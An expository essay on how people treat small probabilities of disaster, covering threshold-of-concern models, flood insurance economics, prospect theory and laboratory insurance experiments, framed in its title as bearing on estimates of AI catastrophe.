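# How people and institutions treat small probabilities of disaster, and what this implies for estimates of AI catastrophe

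## The claim that small risks are treated as zero

In the psychology and economics of risk, the threshold of concern is the probability below which a person treats a possible disaster as if it could not happen, and so takes no precautions against it. Researchers took up the idea in the 1970s while trying to explain why so few Americans on flood plains bought flood insurance, even though the federal government paid much of the premium. Some people put the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster at a few percent. If most people ignore risks of that size, such estimates will prompt little effort to reduce the danger.

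The usual example is a homeowner whose house has a 1% chance of flooding each year. If that risk stays constant and floods in different years are independent, her chance of avoiding a flood for n years is 0.99^n, so her chance of at least one flood is 1 − 0.99^n. Over a 30-year mortgage, that is 26%. The chance of a flood on any given day is about 0.0027%.

| Period | Chance of at least one flood |
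| --- | --- |
| One day | 0.0027% |
| One year | 1% |
| 10 years | 9.6% |
| 25 years | 22% |
| 30 years | 26% |
| 50 years | 39% |

Every row describes the same house, but 26% sounds like a risk a careful person would deal with, while 0.0027% sounds like nothing. The same happens with driving, where the odds per trip are even smaller. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) calculated from American figures that a fatal accident happened about once in 3.5 million person-trips, so leaving the seat belt off for one trip looked quite reasonable. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of death was 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury was 33%.

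So a claim that someone ignores risks "below 1%" is incomplete without a time period. A homeowner who ignores any risk under 2% will ignore this flood if she considers one year at a time, but not if she considers the whole life of her mortgage.

### The threshold rule and what it departs from

The expected loss from a disaster is its probability multiplied by its size. If a house has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would do $200,000 of damage, the expected loss is $2,000 a year. This is also the fair premium. An insurer that charged it on many such houses would break even before paying its running costs.

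Let p be the probability of a flood that the homeowner perceives, which may differ from the true one. The threshold rule is that if p is below some level p*, she acts as if p were zero. Kunreuther (1981), in *The Economics of Protection Against Low Probability Events*, stated the rule in roughly this form and credited it to insurance experiments from 1977. The rule doesn't cover what she does above p*. Below p*, she doesn't consider how bad the flood would be or what the policy costs. This is a stronger claim than "people don't like paying for insurance". If it is right, neither a cheaper premium nor a bigger potential loss will persuade someone below her threshold to buy insurance.

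Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how likely it is. It differs from the threshold rule, under which people consider an outcome's probability and disregard the outcome if they judge it unlikely enough. Probability neglect can lead to far too much protection as well as too little.

Economists usually judge protective behaviour against expected utility theory, in which a person weights the value to her of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. A risk-averse person is one for whom each extra dollar matters less the more she already has. Kunreuther and Pauly (2001), in *Ignoring Disaster*, set out her insurance problem as follows, apart from a search cost that comes in below. She has wealth W, may lose L with probability p, and can buy an amount of cover I at a price of z per dollar of cover. She picks I to maximize

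p·U(W − L + I − zI) + (1 − p)·U(W − zI)

where U is her utility. One more dollar of cover brings her 1 − z dollars if the flood comes and costs her z dollars if it doesn't. She therefore keeps buying until p(1 − z) times the value of a dollar after a flood equals (1 − p)z times the value of a dollar without one. At the fair price z equals p, the two multipliers are identical, and they cancel. A dollar must then be worth the same to her in both cases, which happens only if she ends up equally rich in both, and that means I = L. She insures the whole loss. Because p has dropped out of the condition, this holds for a flood with a one in ten chance and for one with a one in a million chance.

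Insurers charge more than the fair premium, which reduces the amount of cover a person wants, sometimes to nothing. The rarity of the loss has very little effect on this. A household with $500,000 of wealth and logarithmic utility, a textbook form of moderate risk aversion, wants at least some cover against a $200,000 loss as long as the premium is less than about two-thirds above the fair one. This limit is almost the same at a yearly chance of 1% as at 0.01%. Most American homeowners buy standard homeowners' policies, even though Kunreuther and Pauly put the loading, the part that goes to costs and profit, at 30% or more of the premium, which makes the price at least 43% above fair.

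People can go without flood insurance even if they have no threshold below which they ignore a risk. Kunreuther gave an example in which the true probability of losing 40 units is 0.3, insurance costs the fair 0.3 per unit, and some consumers think the probability is only 0.1. Weighing their options in the orthodox way, these consumers buy 6.2 units of cover out of 40. If they underestimated the risk badly enough, they would buy none, even without a threshold. He also added a maximum premium, above which people buy nothing whatever the odds, to allow for households that take the risk seriously but can't find the cash. Low take-up of insurance is consistent with all of these explanations, so evidence for a threshold has to come from something more specific.

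### Why people might have a threshold

The oldest explanation is that attention is scarce. *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1977) describes people as having a "finite reservoir of concern". Someone who thought carefully about every unlikely danger would have no time for anything else. Ignoring the least likely ones is a sensible way to cope, but a crude one, because it considers only how likely a danger is, so people ignore some very large potential losses along with the trivial ones.

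If people ignore risks below some threshold probability, then anything that raises the perceived probability above it should make them consider the hazard, even when the underlying risk hasn't changed. For this reason, Kunreuther and Slovic suggested quoting the chance of a flood over 25 years instead of one. Kunreuther and Pauly made a related prediction about insurance policies that cover several hazards. In the standard theory, a homeowner cares about the size and total probability of a loss, not whether an earthquake or a fire caused it. But a homeowner with a threshold might ignore flood, earthquake and wind separately because each is too unlikely, yet consider a single policy against all three because their combined probability is high enough to notice.

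*Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) explains how rational people could ignore small risks. In its model, people maximize expected utility, but finding out the true probability of a rare event takes money, time or effort. In the 2001 draft, a person can ignore insurance, search and then decide, or buy straight away from any available insurer. She ignores insurance when searching takes a lot of money, time or effort, or when she suspects that most policies are overpriced.

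For the household above, a 1% annual chance of losing $200,000 has an expected cost of $2,000 a year, and a 0.01% chance has an expected cost of $20. With $500,000 of wealth and logarithmic utility, the household would pay up to about $2,548 a year to remove the 1% risk, so a fair policy at $2,000 leaves it $548 better off. It would pay up to about $25.50 to remove the 0.01% risk, so a fair policy at $20 leaves it $5.50 better off. Suppose that looking up the flood maps and collecting quotes takes an afternoon, which the household values at $50. The afternoon is worth spending on the 1% risk but not on the 0.01% risk. The gain from insuring equals $50 at a probability of about 0.09%, which is this household's p*.

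Unlike a fixed threshold, the search-cost p* depends on the size of the loss and how long the household keeps the policy. If the flood would destroy $400,000 instead of $200,000, p* falls to roughly 0.012%, about a seventh of its former level, because the household has much more to gain from insurance. If the household expects to keep the policy for ten years, it can spread the $50 over all ten, which lowers p* about tenfold. On this account, people should look harder at a rare event that would ruin them than at an equally rare one that would do less damage, and giving them the probability for free should remove much of the problem.

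The model has two difficulties. The first is that the household must decide whether to search before it knows the probability, using the guess it already has. Kunreuther and Pauly allow that guess to be as low as zero, for someone who believes the event cannot happen to her. If a householder guesses 0.01% when the truth is 1%, she will reasonably skip the afternoon of searching and go on forgoing the equivalent of $548 a year without ever finding out. The model makes her neglect rational given her beliefs but does not explain where those beliefs came from.

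Kunreuther and Pauly themselves raise the other difficulty, which is that a premium already carries information about the risk. A risk-averse buyer who thinks that competition keeps insurers roughly honest could buy at the market price without searching, confident that she is better off. Mostly people don't do this for rare disasters. Kunreuther and Pauly guess that many buyers expect that they in particular will be overcharged, and that a hard sell makes this worse because buyers infer that an agent who spends hours on them must be earning a good commission. They also cite a survey of uninsured Californians who were not poor. Few had looked into health insurance, and their guesses at the premium tended to be far too high. If the same is true of flood insurance, some of what looks like a probability threshold is mistrust about price.

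### Learning about rare events by living through them

Both of those explanations are about people who could look up a probability, but most people never see one. They learn about floods by living somewhere and noticing whether it floods. Psychologists call choices made this way decisions from experience, as opposed to decisions from description, where people are told the odds.

In 2004 Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel three choices each between gambles with small real payoffs. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample the outcomes before choosing one to play for real. One problem offered a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Taking the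 sure loss was like buying insurance for slightly less than the expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who pressed the buttons.

Much of the gap came from how little the students sampled. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times in total, about seven times per button, and 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability would suggest. A small sample is more likely to underrepresent a rare outcome than to overrepresent it. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble whose rare outcome has a 10% chance. On average they see it twice, but 392 of them see it once or never, while 323 see it more than twice.

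Flooding is a more extreme case, because a 1% yearly risk is lower than any in the experiment, where the rare outcomes had probabilities between 2.5% and 20%. After ten years in a house with that risk, about 90% of owners have seen no flood, and the other 10% have seen at least one. If owners judged only by their own experience, the first group would conclude there was no risk, and the second would overestimate it at least tenfold.

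This produces behaviour that looks like a threshold without anyone having a p*. Its distinctive prediction is that demand for protection should jump after a disaster, even when the risk is unchanged, and fade as quiet years accumulate. Availability, the habit of judging an event likelier when examples come easily to mind, contributes to the same pattern. It's less clear that button-pressing experiments are a good model of how people respond to floods. *Rediscovering Risk* (Johnson, 2004) listed as an open question whether the result holds when outcomes arrive at longer intervals than in a laboratory. A student who presses a button fifteen times in a row remembers her sample much better than a homeowner remembers the last fifteen springs.

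### Not worrying enough to bother

The remaining explanation is that people may protect themselves against what worries them, and very unlikely events generally don't. Slovic and colleagues recount that, in interviews after the experiments and surveys of the 1970s, people said they were not inclined to worry about low-probability hazards.

If worry is the cause, and not just a by-product of judging something unlikely, two neighbours could agree that the chance of a flood is 1% and still have different thresholds, because one of them worries more or expects to feel terrible if she is flooded without insurance. Robinson and Botzen (2018), in *The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern*, noted that little was known about what determines people's thresholds, and set out to measure them. According to the Wharton Risk Center's *Insuring against catastrophic risks* (2018),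 1,041 Dutch homeowners imagined buying a €240,000 house in a flood-prone area and gave the most they would pay for insurance at nine different probabilities of €60,000 in damage. They then answered questions about regret and worry. Each person's threshold was the lowest probability at which they would pay anything. This definition makes p* observable, but it picks up only thresholds within the range of probabilities offered, and only among people who have just read the number.

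The worry account also implies that people will not treat the risk of some hazards as zero, however unlikely they are. Slovic and colleagues found that ordinary people's sense of how risky a technology is correlates closely with how much dread it evokes, and only loosely with their own estimates of its annual deaths. Opponents of nuclear power, the prime example, knew that it had killed few people, but wanted much stricter control because they feared a catastrophe. A rule that sorted hazards by probability alone would have excluded nuclear accidents from consideration early on.

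### Why prospect theory predicts the opposite at 1%

The best-known descriptive theory of risky choice points the other way. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, keeps the idea of weighting outcomes but replaces the probability p with a decision weight w(p), a measure of how much the outcome actually counts in people's choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used this formula for losses:

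w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

In "Advances in Prospect Theory" (1992), Tversky and Kahneman model the weight people give to a loss with probability p as w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ). If δ were 1, people would treat probabilities at face value. Tversky and Kahneman estimated δ from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, and the median was 0.69. At that value, a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 0.04, as if it were a 4% chance.

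Tversky and Kahneman's model also transforms the size of the loss. Their value function for losses has an exponent of 0.88, so a loss twice as large feels somewhat less than twice as bad. On its own, this would discourage insurance. With probabilities at face value, a 1% chance of losing $200,000 would feel as bad as a certain loss of about $1,070, roughly half the fair premium of $2,000. The shortfall shrinks as losses get more probable, so this effect can produce a preference for insuring against likely small losses without any cutoff. It is a version of the explanation that Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977) gave, alongside the threshold, for their results in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*. But when the 1% chance gets its 4% weight, the equivalent certain loss rises to about $5,100, so someone who followed the fitted curve would pay two and a half times the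 fair premium for flood insurance.

That is a long extrapolation, because the sums in the experiment were far smaller than the price of a house. But the students' answers about 1% losses agree with its direction. In hypothetical choices, the median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to losing $3 for certain, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to losing $14. The expected losses were $2 and $4.

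At p = 0.01%, the formula gives a weight of about 0.17%, which is 17 times the true probability, and the ratio keeps growing as p shrinks. The formula therefore predicts that the rarer the disaster, the more people will overpay relative to the expected loss, whereas the threshold rule predicts that they will pay nothing. But Tversky and Kahneman described their formula as a reasonably good fit for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and warned that near zero people may either greatly overweight a probability or neglect it altogether. They had made the same point in 1979. Johnson, reviewing this work in 2004, wrote that "all bets are off" near zero and one.

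The two can be reconciled if they describe different stages of a decision. Prospect theory has a framing stage, in which a person works out the options and possible outcomes, and a valuation stage, in which she weighs them using the weighting formula. A threshold would act before valuation, by excluding the flood from consideration. On this reading, the 25 students overweighted their 1% losses partly because a computer showed them the number and asked for an answer. A homeowner without such a prompt may never weigh the risk at all. Hertwig and colleagues' distinction between description and experience is consistent with this reading.

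That explanation is incomplete, because Slovic and colleagues found in 1977 that people bought less insurance against unlikely large losses than against likelier small ones even in the laboratory. The other possibility is that people differ. Johnson pointed out that people overweight small probabilities on average, but when researchers estimate the curve for each person, some turn out to underweight them. Robinson and Botzen later studied both patterns in Dutch flood insurance in *Flood insurance demand and probability weighting*. Tversky and Kahneman's own sample hints at the difference. When losses had a probability of 10% or less, 22 of the 25 students mostly preferred a certain loss at least as large as the expected loss, while the other three mostly preferred to take their chances.

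## Laboratory experiments on insuring against rare losses

Insurance records rarely show whether people follow expected utility theory, prospect theory or the threshold rule, because they don't include what each household believes about its own risk. In a laboratory, experimenters set the probability, the loss and the price, and can tell participants all three.

### The urn game and the farm game

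In 1977, Slovic and colleagues asked people to imagine drawing a ball from each of six urns. Each urn held 1,000 balls, some blue and the rest red. People who drew a blue ball lost points unless they had insured against that urn, for a premium of one point. One urn held a single blue ball, with a loss of 1,000 points for drawing it. Another held 250 blue balls, with a loss of 4 points for drawing any of them, and the other four urns fell in between. The expected loss was one point for every urn, so the premium was always fair.

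A risk-averse person would insure all six urns and would gain most from insuring the one with a possible loss of 1,000 points. Instead, more participants bought insurance as the loss became likelier and smaller.

These choices had no real stakes, and the instructions may have affected the answers. Slovic and colleagues told participants that they could only lose points, and that they should choose insurance to lose as few as possible. On average, participants would lose the same number of points whether they bought insurance or declined it. But someone who declines insurance on the 1-in-1,000 urn has a 99.9% chance of finishing ahead of someone who buys it, compared with 75% on the 1-in-4 urn. So a participant who wanted the best odds of a low score would find insurance least attractive where the loss was rarest, even without a threshold.

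The farm game was more realistic. Players ran a simulated farm on a computer over five hours. For each year of the game they chose their crops, their fertilizers and which of five natural hazards to insure against, and their results determined their pay. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, tabulated the insurance decisions:

| Chance of the hazard | Loss | Players who insured |
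| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | $247,500 | 33% |
| 1% | $49,500 | 45% |
| 5% | $9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | $4,950 | 49% |
| 25% | $1,980 | 73% |

Each hazard had an expected loss of $495, and insurance against it cost $500. A player hit by the rarest hazard would have lost the whole farm, and two-thirds of players had no insurance against it.

This is weaker evidence for a threshold than it looks. If every player ignored hazards below the same probability, almost nobody would insure below it, and take-up would jump just above it. But take-up rises by 12 percentage points between 0.2% and 1%, changes little between 1% and 10%, and rises by 24 points between 10% and 25%. So if the players had thresholds, they had different ones. If each player insured against everything above her own threshold, the 27% who declined cover against the 25% hazard must have had thresholds above 25%. But they can hardly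 have treated a hazard that strikes one year in four as impossible. They must have had some other reason to decline, which may also explain some of the refusals at lower probabilities.

One possible explanation is that people think of insurance as an investment. Slovic and colleagues inferred from the experiments and from surveys that people see a claim as the return on their premium, and likely losses produce more claims. Ruin also had less serious consequences in the game, where a player who lost her farm still had her living. A player who farmed for 20 simulated years had only a 4% chance of experiencing the hazard with a 0.2% annual probability.

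The threshold rule also predicts that bundling several hazards into one policy makes people keener to insure. Slovic and colleagues found this effect in 1977, and they also found that people bought more insurance when they considered a longer period. But Schoemaker and Kunreuther found the opposite effect of bundling in 1979. In 2018, Robinson and Botzen described the evidence on bundling as mixed and rather small.

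### Experiments with the opposite result

Hershey and Schoemaker (1980) gave people largely the same choices as in the urn game, but with losses and premiums in money instead of points. Their participants preferred to insure against the rare, large losses, according to Theil's *To Insure or not to Insure* (2000). Hershey and Schoemaker suspected that the results differed from those of the urn game either because of the switch to money or because people in the urn game treated the six risks as a single portfolio.

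The portfolio explanation is plausible. Someone who declines insurance on all six urns has a 37% chance of at least one loss. Insuring only the 1-in-4 urn cuts that to 16%, while insuring only the 1-in-1,000 urn leaves it at 37%. A person who looks at the urns together and wants to avoid any loss at all would therefore insure against the likeliest loss first.

Loubergé and Outreville (1994) tested whether the grouping of the questions was responsible. When students answered the questions singly and in mixed order, they preferred to insure against rare, large losses. When they saw the questions together, in order of probability, between 40% and 60% of them bought cover against each risk, with no clear trend. The exception was a group of students who knew something about the economics of risk, who favoured insuring against the rare losses in both versions. But Slovic and colleagues had also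 presented the urns separately, and it made hardly any difference.

Theil also asked the questions together, but without urns. He gave 118 students in Vienna each probability as the average number of losses per thousand, a form that insurers often use. The premium was 100 units of money, equal to the expected loss. Of these students, 59.8% insured against a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 100,000, and 57.3% against a 1-in-100 chance of losing 10,000. Only 36.8% insured against a 1-in-10 chance of losing 1,000, and 28.2% against a 1-in-4 chance of losing 400. The students therefore insured more often against rare, large losses than against likelier, smaller ones, the reverse of the pattern in the farm game. The pattern across the six risks stayed much the same when Theil set the premium above or below the expected loss.

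Theil then pooled his data with those of the 1977 and 1994 experiments, for a total of 491 people. Their choices correlated with whether losses were stated in points or money, and with whether probabilities were described with urns or numbers, but not with whether the questions were presented together. He concluded that the preference for insuring against small, likely losses was an artefact of the original design. The pooled data don't quite establish this. Only the 1977 participants saw points, and only Theil's own students saw numbers instead of urns, so the effects of these variables can't be separated from those of other differences between the experiments, such as country, decade and instructions. Still, a preference that reverses when researchers reword a questionnaire is weak evidence of how people deal with floods.

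Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2009) had participants earn money and then decide whether to insure it. Participants first took a quiz on current events, American history and geography, which paid $60 for eight or more correct answers and $30 for fewer. All but one earned $60, and the researchers left that person out of the analysis. Each participant then decided whether to buy insurance in 18 gambles, presented one at a time in shuffled order. In each gamble, the researchers would draw one ball from a basket of orange and white ones, and an orange ball would cost the participant some or all of the quiz money unless she had bought insurance. After everyone had made all 18 choices, the researchers picked one gamble at random and played it for real.

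Laury and colleagues compared gambles that had the same expected loss and the same ratio of premium to expected loss. People bought more insurance when the loss was rarer. Laury and colleagues concluded that if people underinsure against catastrophes outside the laboratory, the low probability can't be the only reason. This result deserves more weight than the questionnaire results, because the participants could lose money they had earned. The stakes were still modest, since nobody could lose more than $60, and the fair price of insuring against a 1% chance of losing the full $60 is 60 cents.

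The kind of question also matters. In *Black Swan Protection*, Ozdemir and Morone (2012) had 96 students in Jena, Germany, earn between 200 and 500 units of experimental money by choosing among lotteries. The students then faced a 1% or 0.5% chance of losing all or half of it. Three randomly chosen students received €1 for each unit they still had, and the others received 2 cents per unit.

Half the students decided whether to buy insurance at the fair premium. When the probability of a loss was 1%, 79% of them bought it, whether they stood to lose everything or half. At 0.5%, 71% insured against losing everything and 63% against losing half. The other 48 students said how much they would pay, and their answers depended far more on the size of the loss than on its probability. On average, they offered 136 units at 1% and 131 at 0.5% to insure everything, and 106 and 103 to insure half.

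Students with 500 units offered an average of 179 to insure against a 1% chance of losing everything, although their expected loss was only 5 units. The method may have encouraged high bids, because the selling price was a random number between zero and everything the student had earned, so a student who offered about 5 units would almost never have got insurance. Even so, the experiment suggests why other studies disagree. The yes-or-no question directed students' attention to the probability, and the question about price directed it to the loss, so researchers who ask different questions will find different attitudes to the same risk.

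### Two peaks at 1%

Averages can also hide disagreement within a group. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had participants bid for insurance against losing $4 of real money, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except 1%. At 1%, the bids had two peaks, with some people bidding nothing and others bidding far more than the expected loss of 4 cents.

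The bids again had two peaks when McClelland and colleagues raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 1%, which increased the expected loss from 4 cents to 40 cents. Tiny stakes therefore don't seem to explain the pattern. It also lasted through 50 rounds, so it wasn't just confusion about an unfamiliar task. The persistence isn't very surprising for the people who bid nothing. A 1% loss has a 61% chance of never occurring in 50 rounds, so they would often have had no reason to reconsider. The high bidders are harder to explain, because they kept offering far more than the protection was worth even though nothing happened in most rounds.

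Averages are of little use when bids split like this. If half of a group bids nothing and the other half bids five times the expected loss, the average is two and a half times the expected loss, which nobody bid. An economist who fitted one curve to that average would conclude that people overweight small probabilities, as prospect theory predicts, while someone who counted the zero bids would conclude that people ignore small probabilities.

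Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger found the same split with larger sums and much smaller probabilities in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012). Many participants wouldn't pay anything for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Participants given only ambiguous information about the probability of a loss were less likely to offer nothing than those who knew the exact probability, and those who did offer something offered more.

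A threshold could explain the effect of ambiguity on the people who paid nothing. Someone who learns that the chance is exactly one in many thousands can put it below her threshold and stop thinking about it, but she can't do so as confidently if she doesn't know the figure. Other results from the same experiment fit a threshold rule badly. When Schade and colleagues made the ambiguous probability a thousand times larger, the amount people would pay hardly changed. If many people had thresholds somewhere in that range, the increase should have made them start paying. People's worry also predicted how much they would pay much better than their own estimates of the probability did. Both results look more like probability neglect than a threshold.

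### Measuring each person's threshold

The simplest way to look for p* in each person is to ask. After making their other decisions, Ozdemir and Morone's students gave the lowest probability at which they would buy fair insurance in each of the four situations. The average answers ranged from 3.7% to 9%, but most of the students who made yes-or-no decisions had just bought insurance at 1% and 0.5%. Ozdemir and Morone decided that they couldn't sensibly interpret the answers, and concluded that most people had no specific threshold probability. The average is also a poor summary, because a few answers of 50% would have raised it a lot. People may also be unable to report the probability at which they start to care.

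Robinson and Botzen avoided this problem by inferring each homeowner's threshold from the point at which they started offering to pay for insurance. Their 1,041 participants came from an online consumer panel. No one sold flood insurance in the Netherlands at the time, so participants had no market price to copy. They imagined having €60,000 in the bank to pay for premiums or damage, and read that the government would not compensate uninsured owners.

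In the first question, the chance of a flood that year was 1 in 10,000 and the damage would be €60,000. The chance rose to 1 in 1,000 in the next question and was 1 in 100 in another, with nine probabilities in all. Each time, the homeowner either chose to go uninsured or picked the most she would pay for full cover from sixteen amounts starting at €1. She then chose a more exact figure between that amount and the next one up.

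Of the homeowners, 624 had a chance of being paid according to their choices. The researchers drew one of these people and one of that person's decisions, and paid 1% of the result, so €60,000 became €600. The other 417 had no money at stake. The thresholds did not differ detectably between the two groups.

Before analysing the answers, Robinson and Botzen removed 59 people who had refused insurance at all nine probabilities. They reasoned that these people would probably insure only against a flood that was sure to happen, so their answers revealed nothing about a threshold. Of the remaining 982, 79.7% offered to pay something for insurance even when the chance of a flood was 1 in 10,000.

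Excluding the 59 makes homeowners look slightly more attentive to rare floods than they were. With them included, the share who would pay nothing at 1 in 10,000 rises from 20% to 25%. The exclusion makes sense for studying why people's thresholds differ, but less for counting how many people ignore rare floods, because it removes some of those who ignore them most stubbornly. Some of the 59 may have objected to insurance in general or answered carelessly, so 25% is probably an upper estimate of the share of these homeowners who ignore rare floods.

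The 79.7% figure may also overstate how many people take the risk seriously. The fair premium at 1 in 10,000 was €6, but a person was included even if they offered only €1. Someone who would pay only €1 doesn't treat the risk as zero, but they wouldn't buy insurance at any price a company could offer. The answers were also noisy, since 46.4% of the 982 people offered more, at least once, to insure against a less likely flood than against a more likely one.

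People who worried more about flooding, and people who expected to regret being uninsured, tended to have lower thresholds. These relationships held when Robinson and Botzen controlled for income and education, and became stronger when they excluded people who gave inconsistent answers. Neither income nor education predicted the threshold, although both predicted the largest amount a person would pay. So whether someone pays anything and how much she pays seem to depend on different factors, which may be why the amounts a group would pay have two peaks.

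Some players refused to insure even against a 25% hazard, so refusing insurance isn't always the same as ignoring a risk. But the share of people who refuse at a given probability is a rough ceiling on the share whose threshold is above it. At a 1% chance of loss and a fair or nearly fair premium, 21% of Ozdemir and Morone's students refused, as did 43% of Theil's and 55% of the farm players. Laboratory experiments therefore give reasonable evidence that a minority of people ignore rare losses, even just after reading the odds. They don't reveal a single threshold that most people share. Refusals fell as the hazard became more likely in the farm game, but rose in Theil's experiment.

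These experiments probably understate how much people neglect rare losses in everyday life, because all of them made people consider the loss. Outside the laboratory, people may not think about a loss at all if its probability is below some threshold.

### Insuring year after year

Outside the laboratory, people decide each year whether to insure, and they see what happens between decisions. Royal (2017), in *Dynamics in risk taking with a low-probability hazard*, had 156 students in California own imaginary properties that each brought in $30 a year. Each property was equally likely at the start to have a 5% or a 15% yearly chance of disaster, and the students didn't know which. A disaster destroyed half or all of the year's income, an average loss of $22.50.

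In one part of the experiment, students decided whether to insure each of eight properties after reading a 19-year record of its disasters. In the other, they owned one property for 50 years, couldn't insure it for the first 19, and then decided each year whether to insure it. Given the same disaster history, they insured 8 to 10 percentage points less often in the 50-year part.

Among students whose long-run property had the lower risk, the share with insurance fell from 44% in year 20 to 27% in year 50. Among those with the higher risk, it rose from 57% to 64%. Dropping insurance on the lower-risk property was usually sensible, though it resembles neglect that sets in over quiet years. Of the 156 students, 124 faced a premium of $7.50, while the average loss was about $1.13 a year at the lower risk and $3.38 at the higher one.

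Royal also tested whether students gave too much weight to recent events, and found that they weighted old and new disasters about equally, as Bayes' rule requires when the underlying risk is constant. In this set-up, an owner who has seen 19 quiet years should put her yearly risk at about 6.1%, since the record suggests that she probably has the safer property. If a disaster then strikes in year 20, her estimate should rise only to about 7.7%. Students bought more insurance after disasters, by roughly as much as Bayes' rule implies. But they gave a disaster that affected their own earnings three to four times as much weight as one they had only read about in a record.

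The lower take-up in the long-run version seems to have come largely from inertia, the habit of repeating last year's choice. Inertia could make people neglect rare disasters in particular. If disasters prompt people to start buying insurance, owners who face a rare one will spend most years uninsured, and each uninsured year makes the next more likely. They would end up without cover even if they estimated the risk correctly and did not ignore risks below some threshold. This assumes people start out uninsured, since inertia would also tend to make existing policyholders keep their cover. The experiment also used risks of 5% and 15%, much higher than most flood risks, and students, unlike homeowners, knew that these were the only two possibilities.

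### How well standard models predict the choices

In *Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly also studied insurance over several periods, but participants in their web experiment didn't have to learn about the risk. They knew the probability of a hurricane and the damage it would do, and knew that neither would change. 63% behaved consistently with expected utility theory, although Kunreuther and Pauly couldn't tell how those participants had reached their decisions.

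This test is easy to pass. When the odds, the loss and the price never change, a person who maximizes expected utility will generally make the same choice every time, and may never buy if the premium is above the fair one. Someone who ignored the hurricane completely would never buy either, so the 63% who passed could include people who ignore risks below a threshold as well as people who weighed the risk and found the price too high. The remaining 37% are more informative, because a consistent weighing of known odds does not explain their choices.

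Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019), in *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, ran a harder test, using the models to predict choices they had not been fitted to. They first measured 1,730 people's general responses to risk, namely how quickly extra money lost its value to them, how they weighted probabilities, how much more they minded losses than they liked gains, and how strongly they preferred certainty. They then put these measurements into seventeen common models, including expected utility theory, and compared the predictions with twelve insurance choices the same people made at various probabilities and prices.

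All the models predicted the choices poorly, often doing worse than random guesses. They overstated how much people respond to the price of insurance and were wrong about the direction in which people respond to changes in probability. These are errors about how people behave, so better measurements probably wouldn't fix them. Worry and regret predicted thresholds among the Dutch homeowners but left most of the differences between homeowners unexplained. Even a researcher who knows a good deal about how someone thinks about risk may be unable to say whether that person will offer nothing for insurance against a rare disaster or several times what it is worth.

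## Experiments on vivid outcomes and neglected probabilities

When people bid for insurance against a 1% chance of a loss, some offer nothing and others offer many times the expected loss, despite reading the same odds. This may be because the loss feels remote to some people and frightening to others. Several experiments help test this explanation because the researchers changed the outcome, or only the words describing it, while keeping the odds the same.

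In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that probability neglect is strongest when an outcome arouses intense emotion. He accepted that people worry more about a risk of 1 in 1,000 than one of 1 in 100,000. But he thought that their responses differ far less than the odds do, and that fear narrows the difference further.

Sunstein also applied the term "probability neglect" to people who sort situations into safe and unsafe. They treat a small risk as zero until something brings it to their attention, and then they may treat it as much larger than it is. His theory therefore covers both ignoring a risk and overreacting to it, which makes it hard to refute unless it predicts which will happen. Sunstein predicted that the reaction depends on how easily people can picture the worst case.

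He didn't think ignoring small risks is always a mistake. A risk of 1 in 500,000 may not be worth one person's attention. But if 200 million people face it, about 400 of them will probably suffer the harm, so a regulator should take it seriously.

### Telling small probabilities apart

People have trouble with small probabilities even when they aren't very frightened. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) studied how people respond to information about the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant. Sunstein reports that people would pay the same average insurance premium for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. The average was also about the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. In each set, the fair premium falls about a hundredfold from the highest risk to the lowest.

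Each person saw only one of the probabilities, which probably explains much of the result. A number is hard to judge with nothing to compare it to, a problem the psychologist Christopher Hsee discusses as evaluability. People who see 1 in 100,000 next to 1 in a million can tell which is worse, but either number alone just looks small.

People can underreact to a difference in probability even when they see both numbers. Sunstein cites a 1995 study of road injuries by Jones-Lee and colleagues, in which the same people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000, although the larger cut prevents three times as many injuries. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman concluded that people can judge differences between low probabilities only if they have fairly rich context, including comparisons with other risks at different points on the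 probability scale.

These results suggest that people who ignore risks much smaller than 1 in 650 are not comparing the stated odds with a cutoff. If many people had a p* between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, the average premium should have been higher at the upper end of that range. The same goes for the range from 1 in 68,000 to 1 in 650. The results don't rule out thresholds above 1 in 650, or about 0.15%.

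### Electric shocks and cash

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested whether emotion makes people less responsive to probability. They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a bad outcome, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. For some people the outcome was losing $20, and for others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

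| Chance of the outcome | Payment to avoid losing $20 | Payment to avoid the shock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

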